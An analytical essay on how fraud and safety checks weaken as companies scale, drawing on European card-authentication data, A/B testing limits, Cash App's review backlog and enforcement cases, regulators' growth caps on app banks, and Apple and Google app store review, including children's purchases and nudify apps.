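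The usual industry measure doesn't separate a check's cost from its benefit either. Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026* (2026) defines the 3-D Secure success rate as the share of payments sent for authentication that pass. A payment might fail because an honest customer lost patience or because a thief didn't have the right phone, so a higher success rate could mean less friction or weaker protection.

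The fall in fraud is better documented. In June 2021 the EBA (2021) announced that online card fraud had dropped significantly during nine months of progress in introducing strong authentication. The ECB found that fraud on cards used remotely fell by 12.1% in 2021, to €1.28 billion, mainly because fraud fell on payments to merchants within Europe's single payments area. If the cause had been unrelated to authentication, we might have expected a similar drop in fraud on payments to merchants elsewhere.

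By 2024, card payments made within the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbours) without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. Payments to recipients outside the area, where the authentication rules may not apply, had about 17 times the fraud rate of domestic payments. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of authentication, because they mix shop and online payments, and because payments abroad are riskier for other reasons, including older card technology.

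Beau and Lasalle (2026), in *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel*, give the fraud per €100,000 paid online with French cards, broken down by the route the payments took.

| Type of online payment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly authenticated | €91 | €83 |
| Exempted through 3-D Secure | €54 | €52 |
| Exempted outside 3-D Secure | €386 | €305 |

The second row shows that customers who skipped the extra step because the system judged their payments safe had less fraud than those who completed it. Banks choose the safest payments to exempt, so this doesn't mean that authentication causes fraud. But it does suggest that the newer system can identify many honest customers and spare them the extra step, as a refined check should. Exemptions outside 3-D Secure had nearly six times as much fraud in 2025.

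France's payment-security observatory (OSMP) began tightening the rules for payments outside 3-D Secure in June 2024. Its annual report, *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), gives an overall fraud rate for online card payments of 0.124% in 2025, half the 2020 rate. The observatory credits its plan for part of the latest fall, which is plausible, but it is judging its own work and has no control group.

Telephone and postal card payments show that a fraud rate can mislead. Since 2024, French banks have been told to refuse most such payments above €500 a day per merchant. In 2025 the amount lost to fraud fell by 7%, but total payments fell by 21%, so the fraud rate rose from 0.271% to 0.322%. Someone watching only the rate would conclude that the limit had backfired. The observatory thinks many customers probably moved to other payment methods, some of them safer.

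Meanwhile, fraud grew elsewhere. The observatory estimates that French losses to manipulation, in which a criminal persuades the victim to approve a payment, rose by 34% in 2025 to €516 million. All of the increase came from online bank transfers. The EBA (2025) reports a similar trend across Europe, and customers bore about 85% of the losses on fraudulent transfers in 2024. The criminals may be the same ones who used to steal card numbers, though nobody has shown this. Either way, a team responsible only for card payments would record a success and might never see the losses on transfers.

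The European record supports only part of the argument about A/B tests. If removing authentication doubled fraud from 0.05% of payments to 0.10%, a test would need about 48,000 users per group to detect the increase, not many more than it would need to detect a one-point change in conversion. A company that removed the whole check would probably notice the extra fraud if it waited for the chargebacks, but the effects of a series of small relaxations are much harder to detect.

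Regulators' data also has a gap. The joint European report breaks fraud down by payment type, exemption and who bore the loss, but it doesn't count the purchases that honest customers abandoned. Such abandoned purchases may be becoming less common. McConvey (2026), in *Elevated fraud risk brings friction back into fashion for European bank customers*, reports that Europeans are increasingly willing to accept extra checks when these are clearly tied to fraud prevention. But people's behavior at checkout can differ from what they say about friction, and good figures on that behavior are scarce.

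### Vetoes and holdout groups

One remedy is to block any change that raises a measure of harm, such as fraud, beyond a set limit, however much the change helps conversion. Engineers often call such a measure a guardrail metric. It is roughly the opposite of Meta's revenue guardrail.

The veto has to be worded carefully. If it applies only when a test proves that fraud has risen, the two-week selfie test will usually pass. A stricter rule would require the team to show that fraud has not risen by more than, say, 0.02 percentage points. A test that is too small would then fail, giving the team a reason to run a larger one. But even if dropping the selfie has no effect on fraud, the team would need about 310,000 users per group for an 80% chance of passing (at a one-sided 5% error rate), so a small company might never be able to relax a useless check.

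A long-running holdout group measures the effect of many small changes better than separate tests do. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day while keeping some users out of all of them. Comparing those users with everyone else measures the changes' combined effect. In the example of ten changes, comparing a holdout of about 370,000 users with an equal number of other users could detect the 22% rise in fraud. Each separate test would have needed between 34 million and 40 million users in each group.

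A holdout can't show which of the ten changes did the damage, and it still leaves out victims who are in neither group. It also helps only if someone measures the harm, and a company could keep a holdout for years and use it only to measure revenue.

### Google's ad-blindness experiments

The best example of a company measuring a delayed cost comes from Google. Showing more ads on a search page brings in more clicks at first, but if the ads are poor, people learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked on Google's search ads, called this ads blindness and set out to measure it.

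Running an ordinary A/B test for longer didn't reveal the slow change in users' habits, because the immediate effect of extra ads was large and varied with the season and other changes to the system. So after about three months the researchers went back to showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from the ads they had seen earlier.

This method gave no results until the end of the experiment. To track the change over time, the researchers added a second experiment that showed the altered ads to a new random group of users each day. They compared each new group with people who had been seeing the altered ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads on the day of the comparison, so any difference in their behaviour showed what the long-term group had learned. Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click moved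 gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads.

Google used the results to build a measure of long-term value for judging later experiments. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut helped both users and the business, and call the idea that more ads mean more money "misguided when taking the long view".

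Although the researchers were describing their own group's work, this was a real case of careful measurement leading a company to give up short-term revenue. But Google had a strong reason to act, because ads blindness reduced clicks on its own ads. A platform whose scam ads cost people money without driving them away could run the same experiment perfectly and find no reason to change.

### When the harm is very rare

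Google's method also relied on clicks being common. Even so, each experiment took months, and the researchers said they were working with "extremely small data". A harm that strikes one user in ten million is far too rare for any of these methods. If a platform with a billion users put 1% of them in a holdout, it would expect one case there. If the risk for everyone else doubled, it would expect two cases in a comparison group of the same size. A one-off veto would work no better, since most tests would contain no cases.

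Finding no cases of harm is weak evidence of safety. If none of n users is harmed, the risk per user could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because a risk of that size would produce no cases about 5% of the time. For 38,000 users, that upper limit is roughly one in 13,000, nearly 800 times the original risk of one in ten million.

A company can learn more by hiring people to attack the old and new versions of a check. It then knows that every attempt should be blocked, and it doesn't have to wait for rare real attackers. Suppose the new version misses 40% of attacks and the old one missed 20%. By the same formula, 84 attempts on each version would be enough to detect the difference. Reuters did something like this on a small scale when it placed fake investment ads on Meta. However, staged attacks may not resemble real ones, and the company would still have to estimate how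 many real attackers there are and how much damage each could do.

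## Payment apps that grew faster than their review teams

Software can score a million payments almost as easily as a thousand, but many safeguards also depend on human reviewers. When a payment app's monitoring system detects unusual activity, such as a new account that collects forty small transfers and forwards the total within minutes, it alerts a reviewer. The reviewer decides whether to close the account and, in the United States, whether to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury. A company can often add customers faster than it can hire and train reviewers, and when it does, protection weakens even if the rules stay the same.

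### A year of falling behind

Suppose the app Ana uses gets 10,000 alerts in a month and has exactly enough staff to review them. From then on, alerts grow by 8% a month, in line with the number of customers, while the team's capacity grows by 4%. The number of alerts waiting after n months is

10,000 × [(1.08 + 1.08² + … + 1.08ⁿ) − (1.04 + 1.04² + … + 1.04ⁿ)]

which comes to about 48,700 after a year. If the team takes the oldest alerts first, the wait for a new one grows from about a week to about twelve.

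| Month | New alerts | Alerts reviewed | Waiting at end of month | Wait for a new alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12,600 | 11,200 | 2,600 | 1 week |
| 6 | 15,900 | 12,700 | 10,200 | 3 weeks |
| 9 | 20,000 | 14,200 | 24,800 | 7 weeks |
| 12 | 25,200 | 16,000 | 48,700 | 12 weeks |

The company has expanded its review team by 60% in a year, which its managers could fairly call a major investment. The monitoring system uses the same threshold as before, and the written policy still promises that someone will look at every alert. But a thief who takes $200 a day from other users now gets about $17,000 before a reviewer opens the case, up from $1,400 when the wait was a week. This is erosion unless someone with authority foresaw the larger losses and accepted them.

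If nobody makes a decision, reviews are delayed. The company could hire instead, but by month 12 it would need 57% more reviewers to stop the queue growing, and still more to clear it. Experienced reviewers usually have to train the new ones, so output may dip before it rises.

The third choice is to raise the alert threshold. To match the team's capacity in month 12, the company would have to drop the lowest-scoring 36% of alerts, or about 9,200 a month. If one in a thousand of those involves a criminal, the change adds about nine misses a month and is probably sensible, but if one in twenty does, it adds 460. The company can estimate the rate by reviewing a random sample of the alerts it plans to drop, which banks call below-the-line testing, but a team with a twelve-week queue is unlikely to take on extra work. Reviewers can also spend less time on each case, which makes the queue look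 healthy while misses increase.

### Cash App's backlog

Block, then called Square, launched Cash App in 2013. By June 2023, the app had about 54 million accounts making transactions each month. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' April 2025 *Consent Order*, the backlog of alerts awaiting review grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020.

The department blamed this partly on Block's failure to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate and how many staff it would need, and partly on new monitoring tools, which raised more alerts. Detecting more suspicious behaviour is an improvement, and some of the 169,000 alerts may have concerned activity that the older system would have missed, but alerts don't help until someone reads them.

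Block's own procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report. Between February 2021 and September 2022, investigations that led to a report didn't begin until an average of 70 days after the alert. Block filed those reports an average of 129 days after the alert, and some took more than a year.

The department also objected to some of Block's thresholds for bitcoin transfers. With data from one vendor, Block's system raised an alert only when more than 1% of the recipient wallet's exposure was to wallets connected with terrorism, and it blocked the transfer automatically only above 10%. Sending any amount to such wallets is illegal. Block had no risk analysis for either number, so it's hard to say that it openly decided to accept more risk. The department didn't link these thresholds to the backlog, though a higher threshold does produce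 fewer alerts to review.

According to Claims Journal (2025), Block did not admit any of the department's findings and described the case in a statement as mainly about Cash App's "past compliance program". The department credited Block with cooperating, clearing backlogs and adding compliance staff.

### Limits on accounts instead of people

Cash App let people open a "restricted" account with only a phone number or an email address. These accounts could move no more than $1,000 in any 30 days from the same linked card or bank account, but Block set no limit on how many accounts one person could open.

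Block's $1,000 monthly limit on each account did little to stop people who held many accounts. One of the company's own suspicious activity reports covered 91 people who held 16,811 accounts and had moved $1.6 million. That averages about 185 accounts per person but only $95 per account, so few of the accounts can have come near the limit. Applying the same limit to each person would have held the whole group to $91,000 a month.

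Customers Block had banned could also come back, because it didn't stop them from opening a new restricted account with the same phone number or device. In 2022 Block discovered through its own investigation that a Russian criminal network of 25 to 30 people had opened 8,359 accounts with false details. It closed the accounts and added controls, and has since limited the number of accounts a customer can create.

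The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in July 2026, alleges that Block kept screening to a minimum to avoid friction at sign-up. It also alleges that Block had a reason to ignore the weak screening, because it was promoting "substantially overstated user metrics" to investors. If the complaint is right, the growth figures counted one fraudster's 185 accounts as 185 customers. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud* (2026) adds that Block increased its marketing while it knew fraud was rising sharply.

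No court has tested these allegations. California and New York were among 46 states that settled with Block for $45 million that month. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Stipulated General Judgment and Money Award* (2026), Block denies any wrongdoing. A spokesperson told The Next Web that it was a "legacy matter" mostly about historical parts of the business (*Jack Dorsey’s Block settles Cash App fraud claims with 46 states*, 2026).

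Light checks at sign-up also had a benefit. Cash App (2025) says that it gives millions of Americans access to financial services at lower cost and with "fewer barriers to entry", and someone without a bank account or a passport would probably agree. None of the regulators published an estimate of how many such people a stricter check would have turned away. But much of the weakness had little to do with access, because Block could have limited each phone or linked card to a few accounts without asking honest customers for extra documents.

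### Complaints closed to clear the queue

Cash App also fell behind in helping customers who reported fraud. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (January 2025) found that the app had no live phone support until February 2021. Customers who called the number on their payment cards heard a recording telling them to use the app. Many searched online for another number and reached scammers posing as Cash App staff, who then took over their accounts.

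California alleges that Block knew about this by October 2018 and trained its staff to expect messages from the victims. The state also alleges that in early 2017 only a handful of employees handled fraud complaints and other reported errors for more than 10.3 million active accounts. If Block did know for more than two years, "drift" understates its responsibility for what happened with the phone line.

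Customers who wrote in often got form messages, some of which said that Block could do nothing more and would close the case, even though it had not looked into the problem. Block also sent bulk messages asking whether old complaints were still unresolved, and the bureau said it did this "just to clear queues". Customers then had to pursue their complaints again, but a manager who tracked only the length of the queue would have thought the situation was improving.

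Chargebacks, a second measure of fraud, were also unreliable. From 2019 to at least 2023, Block challenged at least 75% of chargebacks on transfers between individuals without checking whether the customer had authorised the payment. It gave in nearly every time a customer's bank tried again, but some banks didn't. Between 2019 and 2022, Block avoided paying 25–36% of chargebacks. Some of those claims may have been false, but a company that measured fraud by the chargebacks it paid would have missed some real cases.

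Cash App's customers were also entitled to a temporary refund if an investigation took longer than ten business days. The bureau found that Block failed to provide the temporary refund it owed on at least 153,866 claims about card payments.

The safeguards also hurt innocent customers. When Block froze an account by mistake, even a successful appeal regularly took weeks, and some customers didn't know they could still withdraw their money. When a platform has too few reviewers, fraudsters keep their accounts for longer and wrongly blocked customers wait longer to be unblocked.

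Block settled without admitting or denying the bureau's findings. On the day of the order, Cash App wrote that it strongly disagreed with the bureau's "mischaracterizations", and that "unprecedented growth" during the pandemic had tested its customer service like never before. The growth was real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Cash App had lacked live support since 2016 and 18,000 alerts were already waiting in 2018.

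### What it cost Block

New York fined Block $40 million and required it to pay for an independent monitor for twelve months, with an option to extend. The monitor reports to the regulator and reviews, among other things, whether Block's plans would prevent another backlog. The federal bureau fined Block $55 million and ordered it to pay customers between $75 million and $120 million in compensation. In another case in January 2025, 48 state regulators fined Block $80 million and required it to hire a consultant to review its controls against money laundering, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*.

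The $45 million settlement of 2026 brings the total to between $295 million and $340 million. Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* puts Cash App's gross profit for 2024 at $5.24 billion, so the cases together cost around 6% of one year's gross profit. In 2018, an executive deciding whether to hire more reviewers would have had to weigh an immediate cost against fines seven or eight years away.

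The 2026 settlement requires Block to staff customer service properly, answer the phone for at least 13.5 hours a day, and stop any marketing that it knows has increased fraud. The last condition is unusual because it directly restricts the growth team. California's *Consumers Were Left High and Dry* (2026) notes that the settlement also requires Block to compensate customers even if the federal government drops the bureau's order.

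Review capacity can shrink as well as lag behind growth. Block cut nearly half its workforce in early 2026. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that keeping the company's compliance and risk capabilities was one of the principles behind the cuts. Automation may let fewer people review more alerts. The average time from alert to report, which was 129 days in New York's review, would be a good test of whether it has.

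### TD Bank's flat budget and PayPal's bonuses

In a charging document, *Information* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice described a "flat cost paradigm" at TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States. Under it, the bank expected no budget to rise from one year to the next, including the one for preventing money laundering. TD made no substantial update to its monitoring system between 2014 and 2022, despite rapid growth and repeated warnings.

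In the backlog example, a team whose capacity didn't grow would have 85,000 alerts waiting after a year. TD avoided much of such a backlog by leaving about 92% of its transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion, out of its automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Nearly all of that money was presumably legitimate, but three laundering networks moved over $670 million through the bank. Unmonitored payments generate no alerts, so managers can't detect the problem by watching a backlog grow.

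TD pleaded guilty in October 2024. Unlike Block, it admitted in the *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2024) that the facts against it were "true, accurate, and correct". The bank said it had "taken full responsibility" and was investing in new controls, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

In 2021 PayPal was aiming for 750 million active accounts by 2025 and offered some new customers a bonus, often $10, for signing up. In February 2022 it disclosed 4.5 million accounts that it believed people had created illegitimately to exploit such offers. That was about 1% of its 426 million active accounts, but equal to about 9% of the 49 million it had added in 2021. John Rainey, then its finance chief, said the company regularly checks whether accounts are legitimate, and that bonus campaigns attract people who never intend to become real customers. PayPal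 dropped the 750 million target and said it would focus on customers who used the service more.

PayPal had a good reason to look for these accounts because it was paying the bonuses. If each account had collected $10, PayPal would have paid $45 million. When a scammer opened 185 accounts on Cash App, much of the loss fell on other people.

### When regulators limit growth

"Compliance functions must keep pace with company growth or expansion," New York's regulator said in a release quoted in PYMNTS's *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App's Anti-Money Laundering Failures*. If they don't, a regulator can slow the company's growth rather than wait for the controls to catch up.

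Limiting growth works slowly. Suppose Ana's app stops accepting new customers after the year in the table, and its existing customers keep generating 25,200 alerts a month. If the review team's capacity still grows by 4% a month, it takes almost another year to match the flow of new alerts, and by then about 101,000 are waiting. A real freeze would probably help sooner, because new accounts tend to cause more than their share of problems. But a limit on growth mostly gives the company more time, and it still has to hire.

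Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) placed narrower restrictions on two app-based banks. Monzo grew from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to more than 5.8 million in 2022. Its checks were so weak that some customers opened accounts using Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street as their address. In August 2020 the FCA barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers, but by June 2022 the bank had taken on more than 34,000 of them. In July 2025 the FCA fined Monzo £21.1 million for weak controls and for breaching the restriction.

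Starling, which grew from 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, agreed to a similar restriction in September 2021. Over the next two years or so it opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 high-risk customers. While reviewing its controls, it discovered that since 2017 its software had been checking customers against only a fraction of the list of people under financial sanctions. The FCA fined it £29 million in 2024.

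Monzo's chief executive, TS Anil, said the problems were in the past and that the bank had made substantial improvements. Starling's chairman, David Sproul, apologised and said the bank had invested heavily in putting things right. Both banks carried out large programmes to repair their controls, and Starling's review found the sanctions fault. But both opened many accounts in breach of the restrictions, which required them to recognise high-risk customers, something they did badly. We also can't tell from the FCA's fines how much crime the restrictions prevented, or how many of the accounts opened in breach of them did any harm.

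Germany's regulator, BaFin, chose a limit that was much easier to check. In late 2021 it capped N26, a Berlin app-based bank, at 50,000 new customers a month, down from the roughly 170,000 it had reportedly been adding. BaFin had already appointed a special monitor and fined the bank €4.25 million for filing suspicious activity reports late. It raised the cap slightly in late 2023 and removed it in June 2024, which suggests it thought the bank's controls had improved enough.

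But late reporting continued under the cap. In May 2024 BaFin fined N26 another €9.2 million for late reports in 2022, the cap's first full year. N26 said it had since improved its reporting. Cutting new customers by more than two-thirds evidently didn't fix the problem within a year, which is what we would expect from the example of Ana's app.

It's hard to say how much of the later improvement was due to the cap, because BaFin also imposed a monitor, fines and orders to improve the controls, and no similar bank faced those measures without a cap. The best argument for the cap is financial. If N26 would otherwise have kept adding 170,000 customers a month, the cap prevented roughly 3.5 million sign-ups. The two fines come to less than €4 per lost sign-up, so the cap cost N26 more than the fines if an average sign-up was worth more than €4 to the bank. The cap also gave N26 a reason to fix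 its controls quickly, because every month of delay meant more lost sign-ups.

However, the cap was a blunt safeguard. If 1% of the people N26 turned away each month were criminals, it was refusing 118,800 honest people along with 1,200 criminals. Most of the honest people could open an account elsewhere, but so could the criminals, perhaps at a bank with weaker checks.

US regulators have instead capped a bank's total assets, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo in 2018. TD Bank's 2024 penalties included an asset cap on its American business. If TD falls behind on the required repairs, the regulator can lower the cap, and Financial Services Perspectives (2024) suggests this could hurt its share price more than the fines.

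## App stores that earn from the apps they approve

Apple and Google check apps before customers can download them and take a share of what customers spend on them, so they earn nothing from an app they reject. The standard commission has long been 30%, although in late 2020 Apple cut it to 15% for developers earning less than $1 million a year.

Much of what outsiders know about Apple's app review comes from a lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, filed in 2020. Epic sued over Apple's commission and its rule that iPhone users could get apps only from Apple's store. Apple argued that the rule kept users safe, so the quality of its review became an issue at the trial.

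### How an app gets approved

A developer registers with Apple, pays a $99 fee and agrees not to hide features from the reviewers. When the developer submits an app, software scans it for known malware and other warning signs. A human reviewer then checks that the app matches its description and that the permissions it requests make sense. For example, a tic-tac-toe game shouldn't need a user's health data. If the reviewer rejects the app, the developer can fix it and resubmit, or appeal to a board inside Apple. Apple reviews updates too. After approval, Apple can still remove the app or close the developer's account, which takes down everything the developer sells.

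Apart from human review, the iphone's operating system stops apps from doing things the user hasn't allowed. Review matters most when an app tricks people into giving permission, or does something harmful that needs no special permission, such as charging $8 a week for nothing.

Developers mostly complain about false positives and delay, since they can't sell an app while it awaits review. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), Apple responded to such complaints by promising to finish 50% of reviews within 24 hours and 90% within 48. Apple claimed to finish 96% within 24 hours. The head of one app company testified that these statistics were skewed, but nobody at the trial explored why.

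These targets measure only speed, so a reviewer helps to meet them by wrongly approving an app in one minute and makes them harder to meet by spending an hour uncovering a scam.

Around the time of the trial, Apple said that about 500 reviewers handled 100,000 submissions a week. That is 40 per reviewer each day, or 12 minutes per submission over eight hours. Many submissions are small updates that need less time, so reviewers can spend longer on new apps. In 2025 Apple received 9.1 million submissions, about 175,000 a week. With the same 500 reviewers, the average would fall to just under seven minutes, and Apple would need about 875 to restore it to 12. The payment apps' backlogs reflect the same problem, but a team that has to meet a deadline will tend to shorten its reviews instead of letting a queue build up.

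### The evidence in Epic v. Apple

The trial documents show that Apple took seven months to discover that it had approved two games featuring school shootings. According to a news report quoted by the software developer Michael Tsai in *Court Documents About Epic v. Google and App Store*, Apple staff discussing the failure internally blamed the fact that "it took a total of 32 seconds to review both apps". That is 16 seconds per app, compared with an average of perhaps 12 minutes.

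Some of Apple's own managers harshly criticised how it screened apps. AppleInsider's *Phil Schiller expressed concern over scam apps as early as 2012* (2021) describes an email that Schiller, a senior executive, sent after an obvious copy of a popular game became the store's top free app. "Is no one minding the store?" he asked. Eric Friedman, who ran a fraud engineering unit at Apple, compared the store's defences to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight" and app review to a greeter at a Hawaiian airport rather than a drug-sniffing dog. 9to5Mac points out that Friedman may have meant only the automated checks, not the whole process. Epic picked these quotes to win a case, and they are weak evidence of how often app review failed.

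Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of app review, testified that the error rate in 2015 was around 15%, which is the closest figure we have to a failure rate. The district court called this "relatively small". It doesn't sound small for a safeguard that handles millions of apps, but the figure doesn't separate wrongful approvals from wrongful rejections, so we can't tell how many harmful apps got through.

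The court found that review did improve security, mainly by catching apps that trick their users. It dismissed the school-shooting games and similar examples as largely anecdotal, because Epic hadn't shown what the store would look like without review. That is a fair answer to whether review is better than nothing, but it doesn't show whether Apple's review was as good as it should have been, and the judge noted that the record contained no standard for measuring that. The evidence also didn't track how many bad apps got through over time, so it can't show that review got worse. Still, the judge doubted Apple's claim that its store was as carefully selected with some 2 million apps as it had been with 500.

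Apple also argued that full review might not scale if developers could distribute apps elsewhere, because they expect quick decisions. The judge replied that Apple already reviewed every app in its store, so expanding review depended on how much it chose to spend and how many reviewers it could find.

Apple could have afforded more reviewers. Epic's expert estimated that the App Store's operating margin was above 75% in 2018 and 2019. Apple disputed his analysis, but the court found it consistent with Apple's internal figures. If a reviewer costs $100,000 a year (an invented figure), 500 more would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.3% of the $18.8 billion Apple spent on research and development in 2020.

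Epic lost most of its case, and an appeals court largely upheld the ruling in 2023. Apple called that decision a "resounding victory", according to Fortune (2023).

### What Apple's fraud figures count

Apple's best evidence for its safeguards is its annual fraud report. *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) covers 2025, when the company rejected more than 2 million of 9.1 million submissions, including over 443,000 for privacy violations and 371,000 for being spam, copies of other apps or otherwise misleading. Apple also stopped criminals from using 5.4 million stolen cards. It says that AI tools now spot suspicious patterns and changes so human reviewers can concentrate on difficult cases, and that review has "seamlessly scaled" as submissions have risen.

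These numbers show that Apple does a lot of checking, but not how well it works. The 22% rejection rate would rise if more scammers applied, if reviewers got better at catching them, or if reviewers wrongly rejected more honest developers. The judge in the Epic case made the same point about the rejection rates both sides cited.

Apple does report one figure for apps that review failed to stop. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and then changed to commit financial fraud. It rejected about 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. The two categories don't match exactly, and reviewers can't find a feature that a developer adds after approval. But removing apps after approval is evidently a large part of policing the store, and Apple doesn't say how long the 59,000 apps were available or how much their users lost.

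### Purchases by children

A much simpler safeguard, the password prompt at the payment step, failed. Many free games sell virtual goods, and the prompt was the only protection against a child playing on a parent's device and buying them with the parent's stored card.

After someone entered the password on an Apple device, anyone holding it could keep buying for 15 minutes without retyping it. Apple didn't tell parents this. In January 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Apple had received at least tens of thousands of complaints about children's purchases. One customer reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game Tap Pet Hotel.

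Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to get clear consent for each charge. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, told staff that the order required nothing Apple wasn't already planning to do. Under an earlier settlement, he said, the company had emailed 28 million customers about refunds and received 37,000 claims. Joshua Wright, an FTC commissioner, voted against the action, arguing that only a tiny share of customers had suffered harm and that the window was convenient for the rest. The majority answered that Apple could have kept the window and told people about it, which would have preserved nearly all the convenience.

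Amazon launched in-app purchases in November 2011 with no password prompt, eight months after Apple had tightened its password requirement. Within weeks, according to the FTC's 2014 complaint, an Amazon employee wrote that this was "clearly causing problems for a large percentage of our customers" and called it a "near house on fire".

In March 2012 Amazon began asking for a password for single charges above $20, but a child could still make any number of smaller purchases. Staff reasoned in an internal email that parents would more easily get upset about an unprotected $99 purchase than a $20 one. That may be right about complaints, but ten purchases at $19 cost a family more than one at $99. Amazon didn't get proper consent on its newer devices until June 2014, shortly before the FTC sued. Staff had clearly described the harm in 2011, so it's hard to attribute the following two and a half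 years of delay to inattention.

Amazon said it had offered parental controls from the start and refunded customers who complained. A federal judge ruled against it in 2016, finding that many customers didn't know about the charges and that even getting a refund took time. After both sides dropped their appeals in 2017, the FTC said more than $70 million in charges might qualify for refunds. Google, where some employees had called children's purchases "family fraud", had settled similar claims in 2014 for at least $19 million.

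Refunds can make it unprofitable for a store to remove the prompt. On a $10 purchase, the store keeps $3. If it never gives refunds, removing the prompt always pays, because a child's purchase earns as much as an adult's. If it has to refund the full $10 and can't recover the developer's share, it loses $7 on each unauthorised purchase. Removing the prompt then pays only if it brings in more than 2.3 genuine purchases for every unauthorised one. But the store takes this loss only when it gives a refund, and many parents never ask for one.

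### "Nudify" apps in both stores

Apple and Google both ban "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people from ordinary photographs. In January 2026, researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the apps that came up, along with others from a list shared by CNBC. They used pictures of women who don't exist and tried only free features. Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* lists 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 38 in both. In Apple's store, a search for "nudify" returned an ad for one of the apps, followed by Grok, the chatbot whose image tools were causing an outcry that month.

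Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned the developers of others. Google removed 31. Many of these apps had nothing hidden in them, and a reviewer could have found the problem by uploading one picture and typing one sentence. Some developers said they hadn't intended this use. The Polish maker of a dressing-up app agreed that the app "should not behave in this way" and released an update for Android.

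The 64 different apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes. Even at the full 30% commission, the two stores' combined share would have been about $35 million, which is trivial for companies of this size, and many customers probably used the apps for harmless pictures. So it seems unlikely that either company kept the apps for the money, and more plausible that nobody had looked closely enough. But the apps had been downloaded 705 million times, so even a few dozen missed apps among millions can reach a lot of people.

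Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown measured what share of apps in one category were unsafe, which the January count doesn't show. They tested 155 face-swapping apps, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Of these, 109 could make nonconsensual nudes, and another 16 refused only some attempts.

In April, Campaign for Accountability said in its *TTP Report* (2026) that the stores' search suggestions and ads were leading users to nudify apps. Google said it investigates reported violations and takes "appropriate action", while Apple declined to comment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. In July, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026). Apple then took down several.

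In October, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could download 135 nudify apps. Even with parental controls on, the Apple account could download 24 and the Google account 51, according to 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the findings. Developers had labelled many of the apps as suitable for children, so the controls did not block them. One face-swapping app whose icon showed a sex act was rated for ages four and up.

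The count of 135 can't be compared directly with January's 64 because the searches were different. The newer count also includes apps that could only put people in bikinis or lingerie, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). The 135 apps had made $3.9 billion in revenue. Sherman's *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) attributes this revenue to Apple and Google, but it is the apps' total, of which the stores would have kept at most 30%.

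Google said it had restricted related searches and suspended apps that broke its rules. Apple said it bans nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review. It also tightened its rules that month. According to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026), apps must now actively prevent nonconsensual intimate images, and developers who disguise an app's purpose during review can lose their accounts.

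Disguised apps are much harder for reviewers to catch. In November, Wired described a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites that posed as language tutors or fitness coaches. Each app contacted a server that decided whether to show the user the explicit version. Coming from an ad on Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger, so a reviewer who opened the app normally might see only the language tutor. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, argues that review can police this deception only after the fact. That seems mostly right, though Apple could check for it by downloading approved apps through their ads, as an ordinary customer would.

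Stricter enforcement also produces false positives. Shoemaker, the former head of app review, writes that since about mid-2026 reviewers have been closing developers' accounts for dishonesty "with no apparent oversight". When he ran the team, a separate fraud unit made those decisions. He describes a photo-app developer whose termination notice cited no app, date or screenshot. Shoemaker is well informed, but he is only one critic and gives no count of wrongful closures.

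### A store without rivals

Companies often say that stricter safeguards would lose them customers to competitors. Apple can't easily say this about app review. Until 2024, when European Union law forced it to allow other app marketplaces there, the App Store was the only ordinary way for users to get iPhone apps and for developers to distribute them. The school-shooting games and the copied game at the top of the charts date from that period. So removing competition between stores doesn't by itself produce careful review. Apple still had developers complaining about delays, a target for review speed and a reason to limit staff costs.

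Apple did compete with Android phones, but a reputation for safety helped it do so. The court cited internal surveys in which 50% to 62% of users in most countries said security and privacy were important in their decision to buy an iPhone. But buyers can't see how carefully Apple reviews apps, only how it advertises.

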